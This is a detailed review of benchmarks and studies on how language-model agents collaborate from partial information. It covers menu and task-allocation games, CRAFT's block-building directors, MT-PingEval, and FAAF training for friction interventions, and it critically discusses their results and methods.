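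### Menus and task lists with a known optimum

Unlike a maze, which has a correct route, many practical problems have plans that range from poor to excellent. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 180 such problems, 60 each of three kinds, in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*.

**Numeric menus** ask two agents to choose dishes for two guests. Each agent knows about 40% to 60% of the ingredients in stock and how one guest rates every dish. A menu's reward is

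*R* = valid × Σ *c*ⱼ,

where *c*ⱼ is the two guests' combined score for dish *j*, the sum runs over the dishes on the menu, and "valid" is 1 if the ingredients suffice and 0 if they don't.

For example, suppose the kitchen has four eggs and three tomatoes:

| Dish | Eggs | Tomatoes | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omelette | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Shakshuka | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Egg sandwiches | 2 | 0 | 6 |
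| Tomato salad | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The best menu is shakshuka and sandwiches, with a reward of 13. Starting with the highest-scoring dish leads to omelette and salad, with a reward of 12. Omelette and shakshuka would be worth 15, but they need five eggs, so the reward is 0.

With many more dishes, the best menu is hard to spot, but a standard solver can find it. The solver sets *x*ⱼ to 1 for each dish it includes and 0 for the rest, and maximises Σ *c*ⱼ*x*ⱼ without exceeding the stock of any ingredient. Wang and colleagues report the group's reward as a percentage of this maximum. In the example, omelette and salad would score 92%.

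**Verbal menus** replace the ratings with incomplete descriptions of the guests. Each agent sees a guest's allergies with a probability of 0.7 or 0.8, and health goals with a probability of 0.4 or 0.5. If these draws are independent, neither agent knows a guest's health goals 30% of the time. Agents that communicate perfectly may therefore still score below 100, so a single agent with both agents' information is a better reference point than the solver.

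In **task allocation**, three agents divide up ten tasks. Each agent knows its own time and equipment and sees a fragment of the shared resources, such as the budget. The agents have to add these fragments together, and one agent, the leader, makes the final decision. The reward is the sum of the chosen agents' efficiency on their tasks, and again falls to 0 if the plan exceeds any limit.

Groups had up to six rounds. The researchers also gave all the information to a single agent, which had to decide in one round. The averages without external tools were:

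| Model | Numeric menus, group / single | Verbal menus, group / single | Allocation, group / single |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.6 / 96.7 | 56.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 91.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.4 / 97.4 | 78.5 / 92.5 | 53.5 / 79.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.6 / 95.7 | 65.0 / 75.6 | 60.1 / 58.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.1 / 94.6 | 28.2 / 84.6 | 49.7 / 40.5 |

Wang and colleagues switched off the models' internal reasoning to make effort and cost comparable across models. The prompts still asked for written reasoning, but the scores probably understate what models such as GPT-5.1 can do in normal use.

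GPT-4.1-mini can plan a numeric menu alone, scoring 94.6, but only 13% of the menus it planned in pairs were valid. Its agents often overestimated how much of an ingredient the kitchen had.

GPT-5.1's pairs averaged 56.0 on verbal menus because only 60% of their menus were valid. The valid ones averaged about 93 (56.0 divided by 0.6), slightly above the single agent's 90.7. The pairs chose good dishes but often too many for the ingredients. Under a more lenient score that credits the feasible part of an invalid menu, the other 40% averaged about 60, so most were partly workable. GPT-5.1 never made this mistake with numeric menus, where the agents divide the ingredients in the same way. This may be because messages have a length limit, and describing the guests in words leaves less room to list the stock.

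In allocation, 98% of GPT-5.1's group plans were valid, and the loss came from plans that achieved too little. A tester couldn't tell from the averages alone (56.0 and 80.3) that the first group needs to count more carefully and the second needs to be less cautious.

### When discussion beats a single agent

GLM-4.7 and GPT-4.1-mini did better at allocation in groups than alone, although each group member had less information than the single agent. GLM-4.7's groups led by 1.6 points, which is well within the statistical error. GPT-4.1-mini's groups led by 9.2 points, which is also uncertain, but their lead grew to 23 points when the agents had tools for calculating and checking plans. Qwen3-30B's groups were slightly behind without tools but led by 24 points with them.

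Dividing the information and adding a discussion are separate changes, and Wang and colleagues isolated them with a third condition in which every member of the group had all the information. The gain from discussion is this group's score minus the single agent's, and the loss from division is the further drop when each member has only its own part:

| Model, without tools | Group with all the information | Gain from discussion | Loss from division |
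|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.5 | 3.9 | 15.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.8 | 8.0 | 34.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 79.5 | 21.0 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.0 | 14.5 | 5.3 |

Discussion helped all four models, but it outweighed the loss from dividing the information only for GLM-4.7 and GPT-4.1-mini. A small gap between a group and a single agent therefore does not mean that the group shares information well. For example, GLM-4.7's groups lost almost 20 points when the information was divided and regained them by catching errors.

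The errors the groups caught were often simple. In one case, a single agent worked out that a worker's tasks would take seven hours when only six were available, then assigned them anyway. In the group version, the worker rejected a plan that exceeded its own limits. With tools, 92% of Qwen3-30B's group plans were valid, compared with 40% of the single agent's. However, a group gets several chances to revise a plan, while the single agent gets one. A fairer baseline would let the single agent review its answer, as Davidson and colleagues do.

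### Questions, calendars and finding the right person

Facts in a text are easier to split between agents than numbers, but answers in words are harder to score. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapts 300 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several passages. It divides the evidence for each question between two agents, which either talk freely or must label each message as a request, a piece of evidence or a final answer.

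In one question, the agents must work out which of two invented writers has won more of certain prizes. The first agent's texts show three wins for Elara Vance, and the second agent's show four for Rhys Calder. In the free conversation, the first agent took the lack of Calder wins in its own texts as evidence that there were none, answered "Elara Vance", and ended the game before its partner had said anything. With labelled messages, it asked for Calder's prizes and then answered correctly. The rules for labelled messages required the first message to be a question, so the improvement may have come from this rule more than from the labels.

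Labelled messages raised the average score of all five models, by between 0.8 and 7.4 points, and cut the length of the messages by 45% to 73%. Qwen-Plus did best, rising from 55.8 to 59.2. The score measures how many words an answer shares with the reference. It combines precision, the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that are in the answer:

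F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Answering "Calder" instead of "Rhys Calder" gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so the answer scores only 0.67 even though the agents have solved the problem. In a sample of 40 poor results, Chu and colleagues classed 40% as incomplete answers, 27.5% as format violations and 27.5% as wrong answers. Agents may therefore lose some points for reasons that have little to do with sharing evidence. A control in which agents have all the information, scored in the same way, would show how many.

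In the benchmark's scheduling task, five agents with private calendars have to find a free 20-minute slot, and their answer can be checked against the calendars. In free discussion, groups succeeded in 1% to 22.5% of cases, depending on the model. When they kept a structured record of free times and rejected proposals, and followed set stages for proposing and voting, they succeeded in 42% to 63.5%. In one failed discussion, four agents voted for a slot that suited everyone, and the fifth only repeated the time. The fifth agent may well have accepted the slot, but the leader did not count its reply as a yes, and the group ran out of rounds without establishing that everyone agreed.

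In all of these tasks, the agents know who their partners are, and one of them must have the relevant information. Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme's *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (2025) introduces PeopleJoin, a benchmark that adds the problem of finding the right person. An agent receives a request from one member of a simulated organisation of 2 to 20 people. It has to work out which colleagues might have the necessary tables or documents, ask them, and put together an answer. The benchmark scores efficiency as well as accuracy, because an agent that messaged everybody would find the information but waste its colleagues' time. It suits developers of workplace assistants better than a two-agent puzzle does. Its document-writing tasks are harder to score exactly than its table questions, which have definite answers.

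### Separating poor planning from poor communication

A group that has shared everything can still submit a bad plan because the problem is hard to solve. *Collaborative Problem-Solving in an Optimization Game* (Jeknić, Duchnowski and Koller, 2025) makes this difficulty a central feature of its task, a version of the travelling-salesman problem, which involves finding the best round trip through a set of places.

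Two players see the same six rooms, with a corridor between every pair of rooms. Each player knows how many coins it would collect in each corridor, but not how many its partner would. They have to visit every room once, return to the start, and collect the largest combined total they can. Suppose the first player would get 6 coins on the way to the bathroom, 5 to the kitchen and 1 to the attic, while the second would get 1, 5 and 6. Each player's favourite room is worth 7 coins to the pair, but the kitchen is worth 10. The best first step still may not be part of the best round trip. Six rooms allow 60 different round trips, so if only one is optimal, a random guess finds it less than 2% of the time.

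Jeknić and colleagues tested four versions of an agent based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in 100 games each:

| Version, in self-play | Valid round trip | Best round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 71% | 28% |
| With a record of the partner's coins | 65% | 25% |
| With a record of visited rooms as well | 86% | 17% |
| With an exact solver as well | 98% | 45% |

The records alone did not help the agents find the optimal trip, although the record of visited rooms made valid trips more common. The solver raised the share of optimal trips from 17% to 45%, so poor planning had caused many of the earlier failures. The agents' score without the solver would have made them look much worse at collaborating than they were.

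The solver still missed the best trip in most games because it could only work with what the agents had told each other. It counted unknown corridors as having no coins and kept the rooms the agents had already agreed on. The agents nearly always proposed one room at a time, so they committed to the first rooms before they had exchanged all their numbers. Only 0.1% of their actions were rejections.

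When Jeknić and colleagues paired the agent with people, the pairs found the best trip in 20% of games with the solver and 10% without it. Each figure comes from 50 games, so the difference is only five games. The researchers did not test pairs of people, so it is unclear whether 20% is good.

An exact solver can also show where a group's points went. In Wang and colleagues' runs with tools, the solver received an agent's current beliefs about the resources and calculated the best plan for them. If those beliefs are correct, its plan scores 100. Any shortfall in the solver's plan is due to wrong or missing information, and any further drop in the submitted plan is due to the agents' own decisions. For allocation, this gives:

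| Model | Solver's last plan | Submitted plan | Lost through wrong beliefs | Lost in deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.7 | 76.1 | 3.3 | 20.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 78.1 | 64.4 | 21.9 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58.6 | 52.5 | 41.4 | 6.0 |

The division is approximate, because a small error in the beliefs can make the solver's plan invalid and drop its score to 0. But the models' problems are clearly different. Qwen3-Next-80B's groups mostly had the wrong information. GPT-5.1's groups had nearly all the information they needed and were given an almost perfect plan, but never submitted it unchanged.

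One transcript suggests why agents may reject such a plan. The three members saw 63, 74 and 204 units of a shared ingredient, and the solver correctly planned with the total of 341. Two members compared the plan with only their own small shares and objected that it was not feasible, although all three had been instructed to add their shares. The leader, who could see the largest share, accepted their objection and chose a safer plan.

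## Building and describing from partial views

Agents in the maze, menu and calendar tasks can state what they know exactly, for example as a cell's coordinates or a free time slot. Describing how an object looks from one side is harder, because the speaker has to choose a point of reference and the listener has to work out which direction the speaker is looking from. When someone then acts on the description, a misunderstanding shows up as a block or puzzle piece in the wrong place.

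### Three directors and a builder

In *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026) filmed groups of four people rebuilding a hidden structure from large Lego blocks. Three directors each had a tablet showing one side of the target, but did not know which side. The builder had no picture and was the only one allowed to touch the blocks. The target fitted into a cube three blocks wide, deep and high. The group finished when all three directors agreed that the structure matched their pictures, and succeeded if it did.

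Three cameras and a tabletop microphone recorded ten groups. Annotators corrected the automatic transcripts, rebuilt each structure step by step in a 3D tool, and wrote down what each gesture meant, such as pointing at a block. Pairs of annotators agreed closely about speech and block positions. They mostly agreed about what a gesture meant, but less often about whether one had occurred. One group took 54 minutes and never got the structure right. The other nine averaged seven minutes, about 190 utterances, and 33 block moves.

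Zhu and colleagues use the recordings mainly to test whether programs can infer a group's common ground, but the conversations also show how people clear up misunderstandings. *CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) reproduces half a minute of one group's conversation, in which 23 remarks lead up to the removal of one small red block. The builder asks "This green?" and then "Right here?", and gets a yes and a no. A director says the block the others call yellow looks green from that side. The builder wonders whether it is a "darkish green", learns that it is a normal green, and goes through the blocks again until the group agrees which one is yellow and which is green. The builder makes ten of the remarks, and at least half of those are questions. Each question offers a guess that the directors can confirm or reject, much as Clark and Brennan describe.

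### How CRAFT works

CRAFT, published in March 2026, adapts the puzzle for language models. The target stands on a 3×3 grid, and each cell holds a stack of up to three blocks in any of five colours. Small blocks fill one cell, and large blocks fill two neighbouring cells in the same layer. Three directors each see one wall (left, far or right), so their views overlap only at the two far corners. The views are text lists of colours and sizes. When a large block runs along one wall, the director at the adjoining wall sees only its end, which is listed as size 1, the same as a small block.

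Two cells in the middle of the grid lie on none of these walls. Nath and colleagues write in an appendix that the director facing the far wall can see them. But that director's list omits the two cells, and the builder's instructions describe them as invisible to everyone.

In each turn, one to three directors speak, one after another. Each reasons privately about how its view compares with the current board, then writes a public message. Separating the reasoning from the message lets a tester see whether a director that has found the right block also describes it clearly. The builder then places or removes one block, or asks a question. A game lasts at most 20 turns.

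The builder is always GPT-4o-mini. To keep its poor planning from dominating the results, a program compares the board with the target each turn, works out which moves make progress, and tests them in simulation. It then shows the builder up to five moves that pass. Nath and colleagues instruct the builder to pick the move that a director seems to be describing, or to ask a question if none fits. They also instruct it to act first on any block or position that two or more directors agree on. In practice, the builder often makes a move that is not on the list.

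Nath and colleagues also describe how ideal directors would choose their messages. In existing theory, a good speaker favours messages that come naturally from what it knows and that a listener will understand. CRAFT extends this to several speakers with one listener:

*P*(*u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃) ∝ *S*₁(*u*₁) × *S*₂(*u*₂) × *S*₃(*u*₃) × *L*(*z* | *u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃).

Here *S*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ) is the probability that director *i* would write message *u*ᵢ given its own view, and *L* is the probability that a builder who has read all three messages works out the intended changes, *z*. Every term also depends on the board and the conversation so far. Suppose two sets of messages are equally likely given the directors' own views. In the first set, all three messages describe the same corner block, and the builder has a 30% chance of working out the intended changes. In the second, they describe different blocks,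 and the chance is 60%. Ideal directors would choose the second set twice as often.

The formula expresses the idea that individually good messages can add up to a poor set. However, Nath and colleagues define *L* as a sum of rewards, one for each message, and each reward is independent of the other two messages. Two directors who repeat the same instruction would both earn the full reward, so the definition omits the effect of repetition that the theory is meant to explain. The experiments do not depend on this definition, because the language models simply follow their prompts.

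GPT-4o-mini also grades the games by answering fixed questions with yes (1), no (0) or unclear (0.5):

- **Spatial grounding** covers a director's private reasoning, for example whether it finds a missing block and the right layer.
- **Mind modelling** covers a director's public message, for example whether it adds anything new or uses what only that director can see.
- **Pragmatic sufficiency** covers all the messages in a turn together, and whether a sensible builder could identify a verified move from them.

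No humans checked these grades. Nath and colleagues compared a sample of them with GPT-4o's, and the two models gave the same answer to 60%, 68% and 83% of the questions for the three graders, respectively. The pragmatic-sufficiency grader is also given the builder's explanation of its move, so its grade may partly reflect what the builder did with the messages.

### Good messages and poor progress

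Nath and colleagues tested 15 models as directors, with one model playing all three directors in each game. Each model played 20 games, one per target. These are some of the results, with the share of turns in which the builder tried to remove a block:

| Directors | Progress | Spatial grounding | Mind modelling | Pragmatic sufficiency | Removal attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.675 | 0.669 | 0.237 | 0.356 | 20% |
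| Mistral-7B | 0.631 | 0.716 | 0.555 | 0.509 | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.792 | 0.706 | 0.492 | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.419 | 0.142 | 0.334 | 0.617 | 15% |
| Qwen-32B | 0.339 | 0.742 | 0.571 | 0.476 | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.285 | 0.910 | 0.775 | 0.444 | 40% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.257 | 0.932 | 0.757 | 0.479 | 47% |
| Average of 8 open-weight models | 0.525 | 0.658 | 0.502 | 0.499 | 24% |
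| Average of 7 "frontier" models | 0.387 | 0.829 | 0.642 | 0.452 | 40% |

Nath and colleagues define progress as the average of three scores: the share of blocks with exactly the right colour and position, the overlap between the board and the target, and the share of cells with the right set of blocks. The published values are slightly lower than this average (0.675 instead of 0.709 for Gemini-3-Flash), so anyone comparing new results with them should check how the code calculates progress.

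Gemini-3-Flash's lead over Mistral-7B is well within the statistical error, but both are clearly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 0.138 difference between the two groups of models is less certain, at about 1.9 times its standard error given how much models vary within each group. "Frontier" is also a generous label, since the seven proprietary models include several small, cheap ones, such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini.

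Directors with high grades for reasoning and messages often made little progress. Nath and colleagues trace this to unnecessary removals. The board starts empty, and 95% of the verified moves are placements. Yet with Gemini-2.5-Flash as the directors, the builder tried to remove a block in about nine of the 20 turns. An unnecessary removal wastes two turns, one to take the block off and one to put it back.

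In a game directed by Qwen-32B, a large orange block lay on top of a large blue one. A director asked the builder to remove the orange block from the bottom layer, where the blue one was. The program rejected the move because the builder had to remove the top block first. The directors repeated the mistake, and the builder tried the same impossible move in turns 10, 13 and 14. By turn 14, a director who could not see the blocks also supported the instruction. The verified moves included placing a small green block, but the builder followed the directors who agreed with one another.

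A human builder would probably have said the bottom block was blue. GPT-4o-mini asked at most one question in about 400 turns with each director model. CRAFT therefore contains almost no repair, which takes up much of the human conversation. The builder also causes some of the failures the benchmark counts against directors. The most common error was a wrong layer, although the builder is prompted to work out the layer from the board and never to trust the directors about it.

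### Do better communicators coordinate worse?

Nath and colleagues argue that directors who make better use of their own view ask for more corrections, which use up the turns. They support this with a mediation analysis, a statistical check on whether one factor affects an outcome only through another. The first factor is how much a director's messages focus on what only the director can see, as scored by the mind-modelling grader. The second is excess removals, which is the share of turns in which the builder tries to remove a block minus the share in which the verified moves call for a removal.

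Across the 15 models, a stronger focus on one's own view was associated with less progress and explained 33.0% of the variation in progress. Excess removals explained 60.9%, and the two together explained 63.3%. The focus on one's own view therefore added only 2.4 percentage points beyond removals, as we would expect if it held groups back by causing removals.

But removals reduce progress almost by definition. If every move succeeds, *r* removals in 20 turns leave 20 − 2*r* placed blocks, which is 12 after four removals and 2 after nine. Removals will therefore explain much of the difference in progress, whatever caused them. Fifteen models are also few for such an analysis, and the pattern does not hold among the open-weight models, where directors that focused more on their own view made slightly more progress (a correlation of 0.31). Across all models, the correlation between the overall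 mind-modelling grade and progress is −0.60, but leaving out Gemini-3-Flash weakens it to −0.50, which is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

The prompt may cause some of the removals. It defines size 1 as a small block, but a director's view also lists a large block as size 1 when it is seen from the end. The board description appears to use each block's full size. A director that carefully compares its view with the board description could conclude that a correctly placed large block is wrong and ask for its removal, while a less careful director would miss the mismatch. This would explain why weak groups removed blocks early in the game, before they had made many real errors. A tester could check this by counting how many of the unnecessary removals involve large blocks that a director sees from the end. People in the original puzzle are less likely to have this problem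 because they compare a picture with real blocks.

Nath and colleagues report no baseline in which the builder works without directors or picks at random from the list of verified moves, but we can estimate how well random choice would do. On a board without errors, every verified move puts a block where it belongs. The largest targets fill 25 positions, and each move fills at least one, so 20 random choices from the list would complete at least 80% of any target. With Gemini-3-Flash, the best of the 15 directors, the builder completed 71.6%.

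If the program works as described, a builder that ignored every message and picked at random from the list of verified moves would therefore have beaten every group in the experiment. The scores may largely reflect how rarely the directors led the builder to choose a move outside the list. The builder chose a verified move in 70% of turns with Gemini-3-Flash and 44% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and this share correlates with progress at 0.96 across the models.

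The grades support the same conclusion, since Gemini-3-Flash's directors made the most progress with the lowest grades for mind modelling and pragmatic sufficiency. In a separate analysis of turns with a verified move, Nath and colleagues checked which directors the builder credited for the move. They discarded 21% of the credits for Gemini-3-Flash and 34% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite because the messages were empty, cut off, near-copies of another director's, or raw board data. The builder can evidently find a correct move and credit a director whose message contained little or nothing useful.

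CRAFT shows that high grades for individual messages do not guarantee progress with this builder, but it does not establish that better communicators coordinate worse. Establishing that would require a builder that depends on the directors. The clearest test would be to repeat the games without the list of verified moves, ideally with a more capable builder, and see whether Mistral-7B still beats Claude Sonnet 4.6. Games with silent directors, or with messages written for a different target, would show how much of the progress comes from the list.

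### A puzzle for a person and a model

CRAFT's builder rarely asks questions, so a test of repair needs a different partner. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) paired 40 people with GPT-4.1 on a puzzle adapted from earlier studies of human pairs. The Helper sees a pattern of four pieces, and the Worker has to recreate it from the Helper's messages, choosing from 24 pieces, many of them similar. Half the participants were Helpers and half were Workers. In half of the pairs, the Helper also received a snapshot of the Worker's progress with each message from the Worker. After a practice round, each pair solved four puzzles that used the same four pieces in different arrangements.

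Pairs solved significantly more puzzles when the Helper could see the Worker's progress. In the earlier studies, human pairs without a shared view compensated by talking more and checking more often. The pairs with GPT-4.1 used about as many words with or without the shared view, but without it they asked for fewer clarifications and made fewer repairs. They mostly accepted each other's messages.

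This is partly because people chose their words more carefully. Some adopted the model's piece numbers and coordinates, with instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0", which left less to clarify. But the pairs still made more mistakes, so more careful wording did not make up for the missing view. GPT-4.1 also handled questions badly. When a participant asked "is that right?", it replied that it could not see the participant's progress and gave the next instruction, when it could have asked the participant to describe the board.

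Poelitz and colleagues also report that GPT-4.1 failed to update its assumptions after a repair. One participant told it to rotate a piece by 90 degrees, then had to repeat the instruction for the same piece in the next puzzle. This is weak evidence of forgetting, because the Worker cannot see the new target and so cannot know that the piece needs the same rotation. A more attentive partner might still have asked. Pairs did not solve more puzzles with practice, although the four pieces never changed.

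The comparison with people is indirect because no human pairs did this version of the task by text. The study had only ten participants in each combination of role and view, and tested one model from 2025, so it is better evidence of what the puzzle can measure than of how current models behave.

### More turns for the same number of words

*MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models benefit from being able to talk back and forth. It gives each of two players 128 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write text, to use over 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns in total. With two turns, one player sends a single long message and the other answers. With 16, each player has eight turns of up to 16 tokens. Private reasoning does not count towards the limit. More turns should never hurt, because players could spread the long message over several turns, and asking questions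 should help.

The benchmark has five games, each with 1,000 examples:

- **Chess:** each player sees a position from the same game, and they decide which came first.
- **COVR:** each player sees one image, and they answer a question about both.
- **MD3:** one player describes a photograph, and the other picks it out from six or answers that it is not there.
- **Tangram:** the same, with four geometric shapes.
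- **Name-game:** each player has a table of people, and they look for the one entry that is in both.

Models mostly did not benefit from extra turns. On COVR, Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning fell from 61.5% with two turns to 58.8% with 16. In the two picture-selection games, every model got worse. The main reason was that they stopped too early. With 16 turns available in MD3, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four on average, although the prompt encouraged players to ask before guessing. Newer Gemini Flash models showed similar trends.

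A flat result is harder to interpret than a falling one, because some of the games may not need a conversation. In chess, one player can report the number of pieces on its board, and the other can usually tell which position is earlier. Extra turns add little for players who find this strategy. The falling scores in the picture games are better evidence of poor interaction, since the players could have done better by splitting the long message across several turns.

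Name-game was the only task in which scores rose clearly with more turns, but random guessing also does well on it. Eisenstein and colleagues wrote a program that proposes a random entry each turn. With 16 turns, it beat every model it was compared with except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning. If both players have 25 entries and each names seven of its own at random, at least one of them names the shared entry about 48% of the time (1 − (18/25)²). The models also mostly guessed one entry per turn, so their improvement is weak evidence of skill in conversation. CRAFT needs a similar guessing baseline.

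People who played a similar photograph game in an earlier study succeeded 86% to 91% of the time, using about 60 tokens between them. They chose among more pictures than the models did, but they could speak aloud, had no token limit and always had a matching picture. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that short questions and answers can work well in this kind of task.

Eisenstein and colleagues also checked whether players gave in too easily. In chess, Gemini 2.5 players accepted their partner's correct suggestions far more often than wrong ones. Of the suggestions they accepted, 90% were correct for Flash and 95% for Pro, above the models' overall accuracy of 83.4% and 91.4%. Players still accepted about half or more of the wrong suggestions, but few suggestions were wrong. Giving in too easily therefore explains little of the failure in chess, although the other games might differ.

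### When to use these tasks

Building and description tasks are useful for testing systems in which one participant sees something and another acts on it, such as an assistant guiding a repair over the phone. They are less useful if the agents can send each other the image or data file, because the system will not need the skill they test.

The Lego recordings are the best source for studying how people resolve misunderstandings, but ten groups are too few to give a reliable human success rate. CRAFT separates an agent's reasoning from its messages, which helps show whether the agent passes on what it has worked out. A game with GPT-4o takes about 12 minutes, so running all 20 targets one after another takes about four hours. Before comparing models by progress, a tester should add games with silent directors and games without the verified moves.

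The puzzle by Poelitz and colleagues is useful for a team deciding whether its product needs a shared view of the work, but it requires human participants. MT-PingEval is easier to run at scale because a program can score every answer. It works well for testing whether a new prompt or model makes agents ask useful questions before committing to an answer.

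## Discussions that start from wrong or conflicting beliefs

CRAFT's directors each see a different side of a structure, so they have to combine their views. A group can also fail when all its members see the same thing, because some or all of them may draw a wrong conclusion from it. The group then succeeds only if they give up that conclusion. To study this in groups of language models, researchers mostly use a card puzzle and a weighing problem, both of which were first given to people.

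### The card puzzle

The psychologist Peter Wason introduced the card selection task in the 1960s. Four cards show D, A, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

Only a card with a vowel and an odd number breaks the rule, so the question for each card is whether its hidden side could complete that combination:

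- **A** could have an odd number on the back, so you have to turn it.
- **7** could have a vowel on the back, so you have to turn it too.
- **4** cannot break the rule, whatever letter is on the back.
- **D** cannot break it either, because the rule does not cover consonants.

The answer is A and 7, but most people choose A and 4, or A alone. A common explanation is that they look for cards that could confirm the rule, or just pick the cards it mentions. A vowel behind the 4 would look like support for the rule, while the 7 seems irrelevant because the rule does not mention odd numbers.

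DeliData, which Georgi Karadzhov, Tom Stafford and Andreas Vlachos published in 2023, contains the chats of 500 groups who tried this puzzle. Participants answered alone and then discussed the cards in groups of two to six. In one chat, the cards were 3, U, 8 and V, and all four members first chose U and 8. One of them then noticed that the 3 might have a vowel on the back. The group added the 3 but kept the 8, so its final answer was U, 3 and 8 instead of U and 3. The members had understood why the 3 might break the rule but did not apply the same test to the 8.

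Everyone in the puzzle sees all four cards and no new evidence arrives, so a group can improve only through argument.

### The Weights Task

In the Weights Task, which Khebour and colleagues used to track common ground, three participants use a balance to work out the weights of five blocks. At first they know only that the red block weighs 10 grams. Red balances blue, so blue also weighs 10 grams. Red and blue together balance green, so green weighs 20. Red and green balance purple, so purple weighs 30, and green and purple balance yellow, so yellow weighs 50.

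Groups get their evidence step by step, so an early mistake affects later conclusions. If a group wrongly decides that the green block weighs 30 grams and uses it in later weighings, it will conclude that the purple block weighs 40 grams and the yellow block 70. When someone corrects the green block's weight, the group has to revise the other two as well. The original data is almost three hours of recordings of ten groups, with notes on their words, gestures and actions.

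### Frictive states and friction interventions

*Frictional Agent Alignment Framework* (Nath, Graff and colleagues, 2025) defines a frictive state as one in which participants hold contradictory beliefs about something relevant to the task. For example, one person believes that the green block weighs 20 grams and another sees evidence against it. Some of these conflicts are harmless. A state is "functionally" frictive if it holds up the task or puts it at serious risk.

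A friction intervention is an utterance that prompts the group to slow down and re-examine an assumption without giving the answer, such as "What would a vowel behind the 4 tell us?" DeliData's annotators labeled similar remarks "probing" and found 3.46 per group, or about one in ten utterances.

Researchers use the term "frictive state" more broadly than its definition suggests. In the chat about 3, U and 8, all the members had agreed by the end, so no conflict remained. GPT-4o still labelled it a frictive state, on the grounds that the group shared a wrong assumption. The Weights Task version of the prompt for finding these states covers false beliefs, rash decisions and missing evidence. Testers should record conflicts and shared errors separately because they call for different help. In a conflict, at least one member already has a reason to doubt the wrong answer, but when the whole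 group shares an error, somebody has to supply that doubt.

### When others reinterpret a message

An intervener can influence the group's answer only by saying something, and the others decide how to interpret it. Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, describe this with a modified-action Markov decision process, a model that Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt had developed for reinforcement learning.

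An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, rewards and a rule for how each action changes the state. In a conversation, the state is everything said so far and an action is the next message. The modified version adds a step in which something else alters the action before it takes effect:

*P*(*a* | *s*) = Σ *π*ᴵ(*a*′ | *s*) × *π*ᶜ(*a* | *s*, *a*′).

Here *s* is the conversation so far, *π*ᴵ is the probability that the intervener sends message *a*′, and *π*ᶜ is the probability that the group takes it as *a*. The sum is over all messages the intervener might send.

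Suppose a group has chosen A and 4. The intervener can ask whether an odd card could break the rule, or ask what each card's hidden side could show. The first question hints more directly at the missing 7, but the group may add the 7 and still keep the 4. If the first question leads to the right answer 40% of the time and the second 55%, an intervener that asks the first 80% of the time and the second otherwise will succeed in 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 43% of cases. It would do better by always asking the second. Someone who judged the questions without seeing the group's response might well prefer the first.

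Nath and colleagues argue that common preference-training methods have this weakness. They offer a proof that DPO and a related method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), learn the messages that would be best if they took effect unaltered. Neither method represents how the group reinterprets messages.

### DPO, IPO and FAAF

FAAF, the method that the *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework* introduced and named, trains a model to write friction interventions. Like DPO and IPO, it learns from pairs of messages, one better (*w*) and one worse (*l*). All three start from the gap

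Δ = log [*π*(*w*) ÷ *π*₀(*w*)] − log [*π*(*l*) ÷ *π*₀(*l*)],

where *π* is the probability that the model in training gives to a message and *π*₀ is the probability that the starting model gives to it. A positive gap means that training has shifted the model towards the better message. The methods differ in what they do with the gap:

- **DPO** minimises −log *σ*(*β*Δ), where *σ* is a function that turns any number into a probability. This loss keeps falling as the gap grows.
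- **IPO** minimises (Δ − 1/(2*β*))², so it aims for a particular gap and penalises a larger one.
- **FAAF** minimises (Δ₁ + Δ₂ − 1/(2*β*))². It calculates Δ₁ with a written description of the frictive state in front of the model, and Δ₂ with the conversation alone.

The setting *β* controls how far the model may move from its starting point. With *β* = 0.1, as in these experiments, the target gap is 5. If Δ₁ is 3 and Δ₂ is 1, FAAF's loss is (4 − 5)² = 1, and training increases both gaps until they add up to 5.

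DPO and IPO also received the descriptions in these experiments, but the description's probability cancels out when IPO compares two messages written for the same frictive state. Nath and colleagues therefore argue that IPO teaches a model to respond to a frictive state but not to recognise one, and that Δ₂ restores the missing signal. A simpler reading is that Δ₂ teaches the model to prefer good messages even without a description.

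Both gaps seem to matter. In comparisons of single messages on the card puzzle, FAAF beat IPO 80% of the time with both gaps and about 54% of the time with either one alone. The judge was a small model that Nath and colleagues had trained on the same preference data, so these figures measure how well FAAF learned those preferences rather than whether its messages help a group.

FAAF's loss has no term for reinterpretation either, so the proof about DPO and IPO gives no reason to expect FAAF to do better. All the methods still learn something about reinterpretation from the training data. For this data, GPT-4o wrote several interventions for each turn of a conversation, simulated the group's response to each, and scored the effect from 1 to 10. Each training pair combines the highest-scoring intervention with the lowest. The 400 DeliData chats yielded 6,000 pairs, and swapping cards for others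 of the same type expanded the set to 68,618.

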